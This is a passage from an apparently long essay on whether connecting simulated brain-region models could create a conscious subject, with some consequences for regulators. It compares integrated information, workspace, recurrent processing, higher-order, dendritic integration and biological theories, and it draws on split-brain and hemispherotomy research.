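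Under IIT 4.0, two-way coupling is necessary for a single subject but not sufficient. In the largest example, each of the eight units has at least a weak connection in both directions with every other, yet they form three complexes instead of one. Five units form the first, two form the second, and the last unit is a complex by itself because it acts strongly on its own next state.

The team also built up the group of five one unit at a time. φₛ stayed low for the first four units and rose sharply when the fifth closed the loop. Adding any of the other three units then lowered it again. If larger systems behave like this, a laboratory could add one region after another with hardly any change in φₛ and then produce a large complex with the next link. An official could not rely on low readings at the earlier steps to predict the effect of that link. Nobody knows whether larger systems do behave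 like this, since these networks have at most eight units, whereas the model of a column of mouse visual cortex has 50,000 neurons.

Thin connections are a better reason for reassurance. Albantakis and colleagues point out that when two large groups communicate through a few units, the weakest cut runs through those units. If a laboratory joined two brain-like circuits with a narrow cable, they would probably remain two complexes, whereas neighbouring regions of a living cortex exchange signals through many fibres.

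### Can outside facts decide whether a system is conscious?

The philosopher James Blackmon objects to exclusion in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (2021). He imagines a conscious system T and a part of it, S. Under exclusion, S is not conscious because T has more integrated information. He then imagines an exact duplicate of S, connected to a device that sends it the same signals S receives from the rest of T, at the same moments. The duplicate is not part of any larger system with more integrated information, so it is conscious if no part of it has more either. S and the duplicate are physically identical and do the same things, yet only the duplicate would have experiences.

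The fifth laboratory could do something similar with physical circuits. It could connect a visual cortex circuit to live circuits for the other regions, or feed it a recording of what those circuits sent on an earlier run. An inspector examining only the visual circuit would find the same activity both times, but under IIT the circuit might be a subject when run on the recording and only part of a subject when run live. In a more disturbing case from Blackmon, neuroscientists embed the conscious part of a person's brain in a larger system with more integrated information, and that part stops being a subject even though it carries on exactly as it would have otherwise.

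Tononi defends exclusion by arguing that there is no reason to believe in many overlapping subjects if they would make no further difference to anything. Blackmon answers that although exclusion reduces the number of subjects, it requires the theory to accept two kinds of physically identical thing, one conscious and the other not. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests that IIT could keep exclusion by giving up the idea that consciousness consists of more basic properties. Blackmon replies that whether S is conscious would still depend on how it compares with the system around it.

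His own solution is to drop exclusion and accept that conscious systems can overlap, so that one brain contains many of them. He admits that this is strange. Dropping exclusion would also make coupling more serious for a regulator, because joining four subjects, which can leave one under exclusion, could instead leave all four and make the assembly a fifth. Blackmon's objection is strong for anyone who thinks that whether a creature is in pain can't depend on a mere comparison with something outside it. But it counts against the rule for choosing among overlapping systems, not against the claim that links can make a subject out of parts.

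### Software and the machine that runs it

The elements in these calculations are physical things that act on one another, and according to IIT's supporters, simulated neurons don't qualify. The essay *Consciousness* (2014) argues that a simulated brain has only a simulated Φ, just as a simulated giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. The computer itself, as a physical system, does have some integrated information, but each element in a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others. The essay therefore suggests that a computer would break down into many tiny complexes with very low Φ, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this holds whatever software it runs.

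In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the principles of IIT to pairs of very small systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other perfectly. According to IIT, the two systems were equivalent in what they did but not in what they experienced, regardless of the simulated system's function. They conclude that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons of a brain, without having a person's experiences. Applying this result to a supercomputer like Fugaku is an extrapolation, because Fugaku is vastly more complicated than the computer they analysed, but their argument gives no obvious reason to expect a different answer.

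If they are right, the fifth laboratory can connect its four downloaded models in any way on an ordinary computer without creating a subject. The link from the visual cortex back to the thalamus is a set of numbers in memory, and adding it doesn't change the machine's wiring. The same is true of a simulated whole mouse brain. The earlier formula S(M₁, M₂, M₃, M₄, C) made the existence of a subject depend on the models and their connections. According to IIT, it depends on the physical circuit, and the models and connections matter only if someone builds them into that circuit. Software rules would then prevent nothing, whether they covered each region separately or the connections between regions.

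Neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips that imitate the way neurons and synapses work, could be different. In some of these chips, physical circuits stand for individual neurons, with physical connections between them. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as people are. A visual cortex model that is not part of a conscious subject when it runs on a server might therefore become part of one on such a chip. A permit based on IIT would have to name the machine as well as the model, and a laboratory that moved its assembly to new hardware would need a new permit. Knowing that a machine is sold as "neuromorphic" would not be enough, because some of these machines simulate their neurons on ordinary digital processors, and others use one circuit to compute many neurons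 in turn.

This is why people describe IIT as both restrictive and permissive about machine consciousness. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* presents it as one of the more liberal theories, under which some current AI systems are already slightly conscious and engineers could design systems with as much consciousness as they liked. The tiny complexes in a digital processor would account for the slight consciousness, and they would exist whether the processor was running a brain model or payroll software.

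Many philosophers and computer scientists are functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. They therefore reject the distinction between a brain and a perfect simulation of it. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that functionalism about consciousness must be false if IIT is true, because IIT implies that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on a computer would have no experience. Such a simulation would insist that it was conscious, and would reach that conclusion through the same steps as the person it copied. Functionalists ask why anyone should trust the person's claim if we dismiss the simulation's. A supporter of IIT can answer that each of us knows our own consciousness directly, without relying on what we say about it, and attributes consciousness to other people because their brains are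 built like ours. That answer is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already think physical structure is the right kind of similarity.

### Calculating Φ, and testing the theory

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a large system. To find the complexes among n elements, a researcher has to compare up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets and search for the weakest cut in each. The detailed region in Hater's seizure model had only 100 neurons, but a physical circuit built the same way would contain about 10³⁰ sets. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. The second calculation, for the amount of experience, is even harder because it may have to include up to 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations, according to Tononi and Boly. That limit is 127 for three elements and more than two billion for five.

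An official could still use part of the theory without a large calculation. φₛ is zero unless every element can affect every other, directly or through a chain, so a wiring diagram is enough to show that some physical assemblies are not single subjects. Software can check this quickly even for a very large network. For an assembly with signals in both directions, however, the official would have to rely on rough approximations of φₛ, and because exclusion produces abrupt changes, a small error could change the conclusion.

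The theory's scientific standing is also disputed. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, largely because they thought its central claims could not be tested. One such argument is that engineers can replace a network that has feedback with a larger one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over any limited period. The first network has integrated information and the second, as a whole, has none. Since they behave identically, no experiment on their behaviour could show that one is conscious and the other isn't.

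Supporters reply that tests have to begin with humans, who can report what they experience, and that IIT makes predictions about human brains. For example, Marshall and colleagues predict that the part of the human brain with the highest φₛ should be the part that clinical and experimental evidence links to consciousness. The Cogitate consortium and other researchers have tested other predictions, and *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* still counts IIT among the leading frameworks in the neuroscience of consciousness. The charge of pseudoscience therefore seems too strong when applied to IIT's predictions about brains. IIT's conclusion about computers is harder to support by experiment. In humans the wiring and the computation occur together, so a successful prediction about the cortex would not show which of the two a machine would need to be conscious.

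## Workspace, feedback and biological theories: what each added region would change

Under IIT, whether an assembly is a subject depends on the physical circuit that runs it. Under most other theories of consciousness, it depends on a process that brains carry out, and many supporters of those theories think software could carry it out too. If so, each region that the fifth laboratory adds can change whether its assembly is a subject. Suppose the laboratory starts with the visual cortex and adds the prefrontal cortex, then the thalamus, then the motor cortex.

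### The visual cortex alone

Neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires the least for consciousness. When an image reaches the eye, signals sweep forward through the visual areas in roughly a tenth of a second. This sweep can pick out edges and distinguish a face from a house, but Lamme holds that it is unconscious. In his view, experience begins when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones and the areas keep exchanging them. Some of his evidence comes from masking experiments, in which researchers flash an image and cover it with a second one a few hundredths of a second later. The first image still sets off the forward sweep, but the second disrupts the feedback, and people often report that they never saw the first.

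On this theory, the links that determine whether there is a subject lie inside the visual cortex. If software can meet the condition, a biophysical simulation of the visual areas with all their feedback could be a subject before it was linked to any other region. Premise 1 of the argument from assembly would then be false, and the permit for the visual cortex would be the main concern. Adding the other three regions might change what the subject sees or does, but would not create the subject.

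But feedback is very common, and the two linked inverters have it too. Lamme therefore has to explain which feedback counts, and he connects it to visual tasks such as separating a figure from its background. A harder problem is that experimenters usually learn what people see from their reports, which depend on regions outside the visual cortex. If a visual cortex had experiences by itself, it could not report them, so it is difficult to design an experiment that would settle whether it does.

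The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex is a doubtful candidate for experience even for someone who accepts Lamme's theory. As Bertram and colleagues describe it, signals pass only forward through the ten layers of its encoder, and feedback appears only within a single later module, which is different from a later visual area acting on an earlier one. Bertram and colleagues suggest building feedback into the early layers to make the model more like the animal. On Lamme's theory, that change would also make the model a better candidate for experience.

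### Adding the prefrontal cortex

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, has a more demanding condition for consciousness. Baars argued that the brain contains many specialised systems that work unconsciously in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it is available to all of them at once. A driver who consciously sees a red light can brake, mention it to a passenger and remember it later. A visual cortex model alone fails this condition because there are no other systems to receive its results.

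Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others turned the idea into a theory about neurons, in which long-range connections in the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex (toward the top and back of the brain) do much of the broadcasting. They expect a sudden change, called ignition, when information enters the workspace. In a small simulation in Dehaene and Changeux's *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, every stimulus caused a brief pulse in the two areas nearest the input. If the stimulus lasted long enough, activity also spread to two higher areas. Feedback from those areas strengthened the activity, and all four areas then kept one another active. Only the neurons representing the stimulus ignited, and they suppressed neurons representing competing stimuli.

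This state could not sustain itself across areas without return signals. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* attributes the all-or-none pattern to areas acting on one another. In its experiment, the same pattern appeared in people listening to sounds, even when they did not have to report what they heard. For a workspace theorist, the fifth laboratory's most important step is therefore connecting the visual and prefrontal models in both directions.

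### Ignition in a simulated monkey cortex

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, produced ignition in a far larger simulation, covering 40 areas of the macaque monkey's cortex. Each area contains two groups of excitatory neurons and one group of inhibitory neurons. The strength and direction of the links are based on measurements of real nerve fibres. The team injected a weak current into the primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds to simulate a faint image.

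Activity in the primary visual cortex rose roughly in proportion to the current and then returned to normal. In many prefrontal and parietal areas, however, after about 200 milliseconds activity either reached a stable level of around 40 spikes per second or fell back to about 5 or fewer. The team counted the high level as a detected stimulus. A stronger current made detection more likely, but the same current could lead to either outcome because the random noise differed between runs.

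In a simplified model of one area, activity can settle at a low level near 0 or a high level near 0.5, with a tipping point at about 0.2. A stimulus temporarily removes the low level, so activity starts to climb. If activity has passed 0.2 when the stimulus ends, it continues to 0.5; otherwise it falls back toward 0.

So a single area can switch between two states on its own. *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* reports the same for an isolated region in a model of the human brain. An inspector who saw such a switch in a prefrontal model could not conclude that it contained a workspace. Coupling lets one faint signal in the visual cortex switch many areas together. In Klatzmann's model, about 17 areas behaved this way. The team had tuned the model so that one prefrontal area would have two stable levels, but the connections determined which other areas joined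 it.

The kind of link also mattered. Neurons receive excitatory signals through fast (AMPA) and slow (NMDA) receptors. Klatzmann and colleagues kept the same 40 areas and map of fibres but varied which receptors and which types of neuron the links between areas acted on. With some settings, activity died away everywhere, and with others the whole cortex stayed active. Only some settings ignited the prefrontal and parietal areas while the visual areas recovered, as in real monkeys. This result required mostly fast receptors for forward signals and a larger share of slow ones for return signals. It also implied that the share of slow receptors should fall from the sensory areas to the prefrontal cortex, and the team found this pattern in tissue measurements from real macaques. An official with a complete list of the regions and connections would therefore still not know whether the model could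 ignite.

One existing simulation already shows ignition, and it would be conscious if ignition were enough for consciousness. It consists of only 120 groups of neurons, and the only information they share is that something has appeared. Nothing in the model uses that information to choose an action or form a plan, so it hardly qualifies as a global workspace. *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* describes a spiking network that comes slightly closer. It learned to connect a signal with an event that followed after a gap, and its developers interpret the activity that bridged the gap as ignition and reverberation. But learning one association falls far short of making information available for speech, memory and action.

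Klatzmann's model also raises two difficulties for the four-region assembly. First, the assembly has no parietal cortex, which is part of the network that ignited in the simulated monkey, and nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex could ignite without it. Second, signals from the higher areas in the model mostly damped the early visual areas, which were quiet again while the higher areas still held the information. Lamme places visual experience in feedback activity, which in this simulation would already have ended by then. Experiments on living brains have given mixed results about how long early visual activity lasts.

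### A prefrontal model that represents visual states

Higher-order theories are also a reason to watch the prefrontal cortex, but they set a different condition. They hold that a visual state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Seeing red consciously therefore takes two states, one about the colour and one about seeing that colour. Supporters often place the second state in the prefrontal cortex.

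For them, two-way signaling matters less than how the prefrontal model uses the signals it receives. It has to treat them as information about the visual model's activity as well as about the outside world. This could go wrong when the two models come from different animals. A prefrontal model fitted to one mouse might incorrectly decode the activity of a visual model fitted to another, much as a readout fitted to one mouse fails in the next.

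On some versions of higher-order theory, a misrepresentation would not prevent experience. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that what an experience is like depends on the higher-order state, even if the visual state it represents does not exist. If his view applied to software, a prefrontal model that wrongly represented itself as seeing red might have an experience of red with no visual model attached. Premise 1 would then fail for the prefrontal cortex, whereas on Lamme's theory it fails for the visual cortex.

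### What the Cogitate experiment found

The Cogitate consortium tested the prefrontal claim directly. Supporters of IIT and of workspace theory agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*.

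The consortium recruited 256 people. It scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from 34 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked at clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letters. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced forward, left or right. Their task was to spot two particular targets, so most of the pictures required no response.

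The researchers first tried to work out from brain activity what a person was looking at. Using electrode recordings, they could tell faces from objects more than 95 percent of the time from the back of the cortex and about 70 percent of the time from the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Using recordings from the back of the cortex, they could also tell which way a face was pointing about 95 percent of the time, but they could not do this with the prefrontal recordings. Combining the two sets of recordings gave no better results than using the back of the cortex alone.

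Workspace theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, since both events change what a person sees. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of responses. Ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect the pattern.

IIT did better on timing but failed on synchrony. It predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture was shown, and activity at 25 of the 657 electrodes there did, which was enough to pass. It also predicted lasting synchrony between the early visual areas and the areas that specialise in faces or objects, but the consortium found only brief synchrony. This failure is somewhat less certain, because very few electrodes lay in the early visual areas. An exploratory analysis did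 find the brief links to the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory predicts.

Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results challenge both theories. The results also challenge higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience. They largely leave intact other higher-order theories, in which the prefrontal cortex only makes us conscious of content held elsewhere. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

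For the fifth laboratory, the experiment weakens the idea that a prefrontal model must contain a detailed copy of what the visual model represents. It doesn't show that an assembly could do without a prefrontal model, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex and saw every picture. The experiment therefore couldn't test what happens to visual experience when the prefrontal cortex is missing. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for related tests in monkeys and mice, which are closer than humans to the animals that most region models represent.

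Ferrante's team also points out that theorists can respond to a failed prediction by placing the process in another part of the brain. They could keep workspace theory if researchers found that other regions do the broadcasting. A law that banned prefrontal models because of that theory would then cover the wrong region.

### Adding the thalamus

Dendritic integration theory gives the thalamus a role beyond relaying signals. The theory concerns large neurons in the fifth of the cortex's six layers, each with a long branch reaching toward the surface. According to *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (Aru, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019), the lower part of the cell receives signals from the senses, while the top of the branch receives feedback from higher cortical areas and signals from parts of the thalamus that regulate the state of the cortex. If both ends are active at about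 the same time, the neuron is much more likely to fire a rapid burst, which can travel back through the thalamus and spread across the cortex.

Aru and colleagues propose that people are conscious only of what passes through this loop. They predict that activity within the cortex is unconscious if these cells do not connect it to the thalamus. They use the same idea to explain why a person's experience depends on whether they are awake or dreaming. *Dendritic integration theory* (Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru, 2020) develops the proposal into a full theory, in which the thalamus controls how the cells combine different streams of signals.

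Some of the evidence comes from mice trained to lick when they felt a faint touch on a whisker. Activity in the upper branches of these cells predicted whether a mouse would notice the touch. When researchers activated the branches with light, mice sometimes licked although nothing had touched them. Aru and colleagues suggest that the mice felt a touch anyway, but call this interpretation bold because a lick is only indirect evidence of a feeling.

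A second experiment tested how the two ends of the cell are connected. ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports that stimulating the top of the branch made the cell body fire strongly in awake animals but not in anaesthetised ones. Switching off the higher-order thalamus, the part that mainly exchanges signals with the cortex, disconnected the two ends as anaesthesia did.

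Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, found that the part of the thalamus that relays touch also helps the cell combine signals from different layers. Its connections cluster near the point on the branch that triggers bursts. The rats were under anaesthesia, yet when the researchers puffed air at their whiskers, about 11 percent of the cells' responses were bursts. So a few cells combining signals in this way are probably not enough for consciousness. Supporters could reply that the coupling has to involve many cells or last longer.

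To meet the theory's requirements, the thalamus model in the fifth laboratory's assembly would have to act on the upper branches of the layer 5 cells and receive signals from those cells, as well as pass pictures to the visual cortex. The cortical models would need cells with two separate places for combining signals. Klatzmann's model has no thalamus and represents neurons in groups without cortical layers. The neurons in Hater's seizure model have no branches, and the mouse twin has no simulated cells. Even if a laboratory connected models like these in every way the anatomy shows, the assembly could still lack what the theory requires.

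The Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex is more interesting under dendritic integration theory, because its neurons might be detailed enough to combine signals as the theory describes. If the theory is right and applies to software, giving the simulation the thalamus it lacks could matter more than adding millions of neurons to the cortex.

The thalamus may be important for the other theories too. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* suggests that forward pathways through the thalamus could help start ignition, while return pathways could help layer 5 cells combine their inputs. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* describes this combining of inputs as a possible cellular basis for both workspace theory and recurrent processing theory. The theories are therefore not always rivals, and one link could bring an assembly closer to meeting several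 of their conditions.

### Adding the motor cortex

Adding the motor cortex would probably change the least. Under workspace theory, it would give the assembly another system that can use what the workspace broadcasts, but human experiments suggest that experience does not depend on preparing a response. Klatzmann and colleagues cite findings that when people do not have to report what they perceive, the all-or-none pattern continues in frontal and parietal areas, while activity in the areas that prepare movements disappears. None of the other theories in this section gives the motor cortex a special role.

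Adding a motor cortex would change the evidence of experience, because the assembly could then control a simulated body and pull away from something harmful. Without one, it might have the same experiences and show no sign of them. If the motor cortex were added last, a regulator who relied on behaviour would become concerned only then, although the link that mattered for experience might have been made earlier.

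### If no simulation can be conscious

Some philosophers and scientists think none of these additions could turn software into a subject. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough for understanding. In one of his examples, a man who speaks no Chinese follows a rulebook to open and close valves, so that water flows through a set of pipes in the same pattern as signals through a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes produce correct answers in Chinese, but Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand them, because the simulation copies the pattern of signals without the brain's power to produce mental states.

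Many functionalists reply that the man is only a component, so his ignorance shows nothing about the whole system. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work all the pipes in his imagination, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This resembles the dispute about assemblies, because Searle's critics accuse him of inferring that the whole lacks understanding from the fact that a part does. But he also holds that no arrangement of formal steps, however many, has the causal powers needed for understanding.

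In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a more specific biological account, linking consciousness to how brains keep bodies alive. A brain constantly predicts and regulates conditions such as heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry, and Seth thinks feelings may be rooted in this regulation and in the metabolism of living cells. A simulated brain does not have to keep itself alive. Seth presents his view as a plausible alternative to functionalism and does not claim to have proved it.

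Jaan Aru, who helped develop dendritic integration theory, has moved in a similar direction. In a 2026 paper with Borjan Milinkovic, he argues that brains mix continuous and discrete processes, and that nobody can cleanly separate a brain's computations from the living material that performs them. On this view, even a simulation with accurate layer 5 cells and a complete thalamus might perform the wrong kind of computation.

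If these authors are right, rules for brain software would protect no one, but assembloids, which consist of living tissue, would still need attention.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

David Chalmers offers functionalists their best-known reply in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the neurons in a woman's brain one at a time with electronic devices, until no biological neurons remain. Each device responds to every signal exactly as the original neuron did. She therefore behaves as before and still says that she sees bright red when she looks at a tomato.

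If the electronic brain has no experience, her experience must have disappeared as her neurons were replaced. It might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have ended it, which seems hard to believe. If it faded instead, at some stage she saw only a faint pink but sincerely insisted that she saw bright red, although she was rational and all her systems were working normally. Chalmers finds this implausible as well. He concludes that her experience would most likely survive, and that any system with the same fine-grained causal organisation as a conscious brain is also conscious.

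Seth doubts that even the first replacement is possible. Real neurons also respond to chemicals in the surrounding tissue and use energy to stay alive, and a device that copied all of this might have to be another living cell. Chalmers can answer that the device only has to copy whatever affects the rest of the brain. A supporter of IIT could accept that every replacement works as described and still hold that experience disappears when the physical circuit changes in the wrong way. The argument therefore shows that it would be strange for experience to fade unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that it can't.

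The argument is also of limited use for assemblies. It starts with a complete conscious brain and ends with a copy of it, so it supports concern about a faithful emulation of a whole mouse. It doesn't show whether four regions contain enough of the brain's organisation for there to be any experience to preserve.

### Whether a statistical twin meets a functional condition

The replacement argument is harder to apply to a digital twin. Each device in the woman's brain has the same causes and effects as the neuron it replaced, whereas the predicted neurons in the mouse twin don't act on one another. Suppose surgeons instead replaced her entire visual cortex with a twin that sent perfectly accurate signals to the rest of her brain. She would still say that she saw red. But it would no longer seem absurd to suppose that her visual experience had ended in a single step, because the surgeons would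 have replaced a whole region with something that works differently.

The mouse twin is far from perfect, and its inner workings differ from the animal's. Bertram and colleagues found that its activity also follows less complex paths over time than activity in the mouse's visual cortex.

Mitelut would not regard such differences as decisive. He conjectures that conscious states depend on patterns of neural activity and not on what causes them. If an outside device drove neurons through the sequence that occurs during ignition, he would expect the same experience. But a twin's output only predicts that sequence. A film of an igniting brain would also show the right sequence, although no frame causes the next. Listing the correct activity values does not meet workspace theory's requirement that systems use the information they receive, or the requirement in Lamme's theory that later areas act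 on earlier ones.

A twin could still meet one of these conditions through its own design. If several of its parts competed to send information to all the others, it might contain a workspace even if its internal steps looked nothing like a mouse's. How its parts affect one another would then matter more than how accurately it models the mouse. So a regulator could not clear all twins merely because they are statistical.

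For the first four theories in the table, the verdicts assume that software can meet the condition at all.

| Theory | Decisive link | One region model alone | The four-region assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Feedback from later to earlier visual areas | The visual model could already be a subject | A subject if the visual model is one; the other regions add little |
| Global workspace | Two-way links between the visual cortex and a prefrontal network that broadcasts | Not a subject | Possibly a subject if several systems use the broadcast; the missing parietal cortex may matter |
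| Higher-order theories | Signals that let the prefrontal model represent visual states | Usually not a subject; on Rosenthal's version, a prefrontal model could be | Possibly a subject if the prefrontal model represents the visual model's states as its own |
| Dendritic integration | Links in both directions between the thalamus and layer 5 cells | Not a subject | Possibly a subject if the cells can combine inputs as real ones do |
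| Integrated information | Two-way physical connections in the hardware | Not a subject as software; a physical circuit could be | Not a subject as software; a physical circuit could be one subject or several |
| Biological naturalism | None in software, because consciousness depends on living tissue | Not a subject | Not a subject |

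## What divided and joined brains show about how many subjects there are

Nobody can check these verdicts by asking an assembly what it experiences, but people can describe their experiences. Surgeons have cut links between parts of some people's brains, and at least one pair of twins grew up with their brains linked. These cases bear on premise 3 of the argument from assembly, that being a subject may depend on how parts are connected.

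### When surgeons separate the hemispheres

In severe epilepsy, a seizure that starts in one hemisphere can spread to the other through the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut the bundle to stop the spread. Both hemispheres stay connected to the body and to the structures beneath the cortex. The left hemisphere still receives signals from the right hand and the right side of the visual field, and in most people it controls speech. The right hemisphere receives signals from the left hand and the left side of the visual field, and it usually can't produce speech.

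In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga used this arrangement to send information to one hemisphere at a time. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that patients who held a comb in the left hand, out of sight, could not name it, but combed their hair with it when told to use it. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, in which the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says that only "dog" appeared, while the left hand draws a fire. Each hemisphere has processed its own word, but nobody reports a hot dog, which would require combining the two words.

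Many researchers concluded that split-brain surgery leaves two subjects in one head. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, note that integrated information theory and global workspace theory both imply that hemispheres without massive communication become independent conscious agents. If split-brain patients turned out to be single subjects, that would count against both theories.

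Yair Pinto and his colleagues argued for a single subject in *Split brain* (2017), after extensive tests of two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely severed by surgery. The patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field, which is the standard finding. But they could report when a picture appeared anywhere in the field, and they recognised its position, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with either hand or aloud, even when they were highly confident of having seen the picture. If the speaking hemisphere were a separate subject, the patients should have been unable to say anything about pictures on the left.

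In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited*, Pinto's team proposed that a split brain contains one subject with two streams of information that never combine. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres could be cueing each other through the body. A tiny movement of the eyes or face might be enough to signal where a picture was or which of a few familiar items it showed.

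In an older experiment, such cueing conveyed an exact number. Researchers flashed a digit in the left visual field of a patient known as Joe. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to correct each guess until he reached the right number. This looks like two subjects playing a guessing game, but it could also be one subject who knew the number and had trouble saying it.

The separated hemispheres also still share some information inside the brain. Patients can tell whether two sloping lines, one on each side of the visual field, would meet if extended. They also see movement when a dot appears on one side and then on the other. Some of this information probably travels through structures beneath the cortex, which the operation spares.

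De Haan and eleven co-authors, including Pinto and Volz, agreed that the evidence was insufficient to decide whether split-brain patients have one first-person perspective or two. Another of the co-authors, the philosopher Tim Bayne, has suggested elsewhere that these patients may have a single consciousness that switches between the hemispheres. The classic experiments are therefore good evidence that cutting links divides perception, but weaker evidence that it divides subjects.

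### One centimetre of fibres

A surgeon set out to cut one patient's whole callosum but stopped early because a nearby artery was becoming congested. The patient, BT, kept about a centimetre at the back, roughly a tenth of the bundle, or 20 to 25 million fibres if they are evenly spread. Bekir's team tested him about six years later, along with three patients who had no callosum left. The team expected BT to share only visual information between his hemispheres, because the fibres there mostly connect visual areas.

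In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient then had to indicate the same place on either that hand or the other one. Guessing would succeed 20 to 25 percent of the time.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
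| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT also named objects in his left hand and compared numbers of fingers across his visual field. TJ insisted she felt nothing when the team put an object in her left hand, although she had located touches on that hand accurately. In the patients with a full cut, Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified responses that Pinto's team had reported, and they think cueing may explain the earlier results.

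Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned the brain activity of patients whose callosum had been cut. They compared four patients with a full cut and two, including BT, who still had part of the callosum with 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. In the fully cut patients, networks that normally span both hemispheres were mostly confined to one. In the two with part of the callosum left, activity was coordinated across the hemispheres about as well as in healthy people.

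Bekir and colleagues suggest that below some threshold, the remaining fibres can't support integration. An earlier patient, JKN, may have kept less of the bundle than BT, and he had lost the transfer of only some kinds of information. Time since surgery could also explain the difference. Patients with similar remnants had selective losses when researchers tested them within six months of surgery, whereas BT's brain had years to reroute its signals. Nobody tested BT soon after his operation, and a few trials with a single patient can't separate the two explanations.

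This matters for assemblies because a brain can learn to use a narrow link, while most coupled region models can't. The connection strengths in Hater's model brain stay fixed, so a narrow link between two such models would keep working as it did at the start. If the models could learn, a link of the same width might gradually carry much more of what each needs from the other.

Performance and coordinated activity also do not show that there is a single subject. The tests measured which information crossed between the hemispheres, although the headline of the university's news article is about unifying consciousness. In the article, Michael Miller, one of the senior researchers, leaves open whether unified consciousness is all or nothing and whether it needs a critical number of fibres.

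Coordination can even arise without a connection. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, showed a 15-minute film to eight patients, six of them with no callosum. Activity in the two hemispheres became more synchronised than at rest, and the increase extended beyond sensory and motor networks. Both hemispheres were receiving the same film at the same time. Two uncoupled region models given the same video would probably synchronise too, so an inspector couldn't use synchrony alone to decide that a laboratory had joined them.

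### A hemisphere that nobody can ask

Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by performing a hemispherotomy. They cut a damaged hemisphere's links to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere can still support speech, movement and ordinary waking experience. The disconnected hemisphere receives nothing from the senses, except smell in some cases, and can't move any part of the body.

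Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked in 2020 whether such a hemisphere might be an "island of awareness", a conscious system that neither receives anything from the outside world nor acts on it. It might have something like dreams. If so, the operation would turn one subject into two, and the second would be unable to communicate with anyone.

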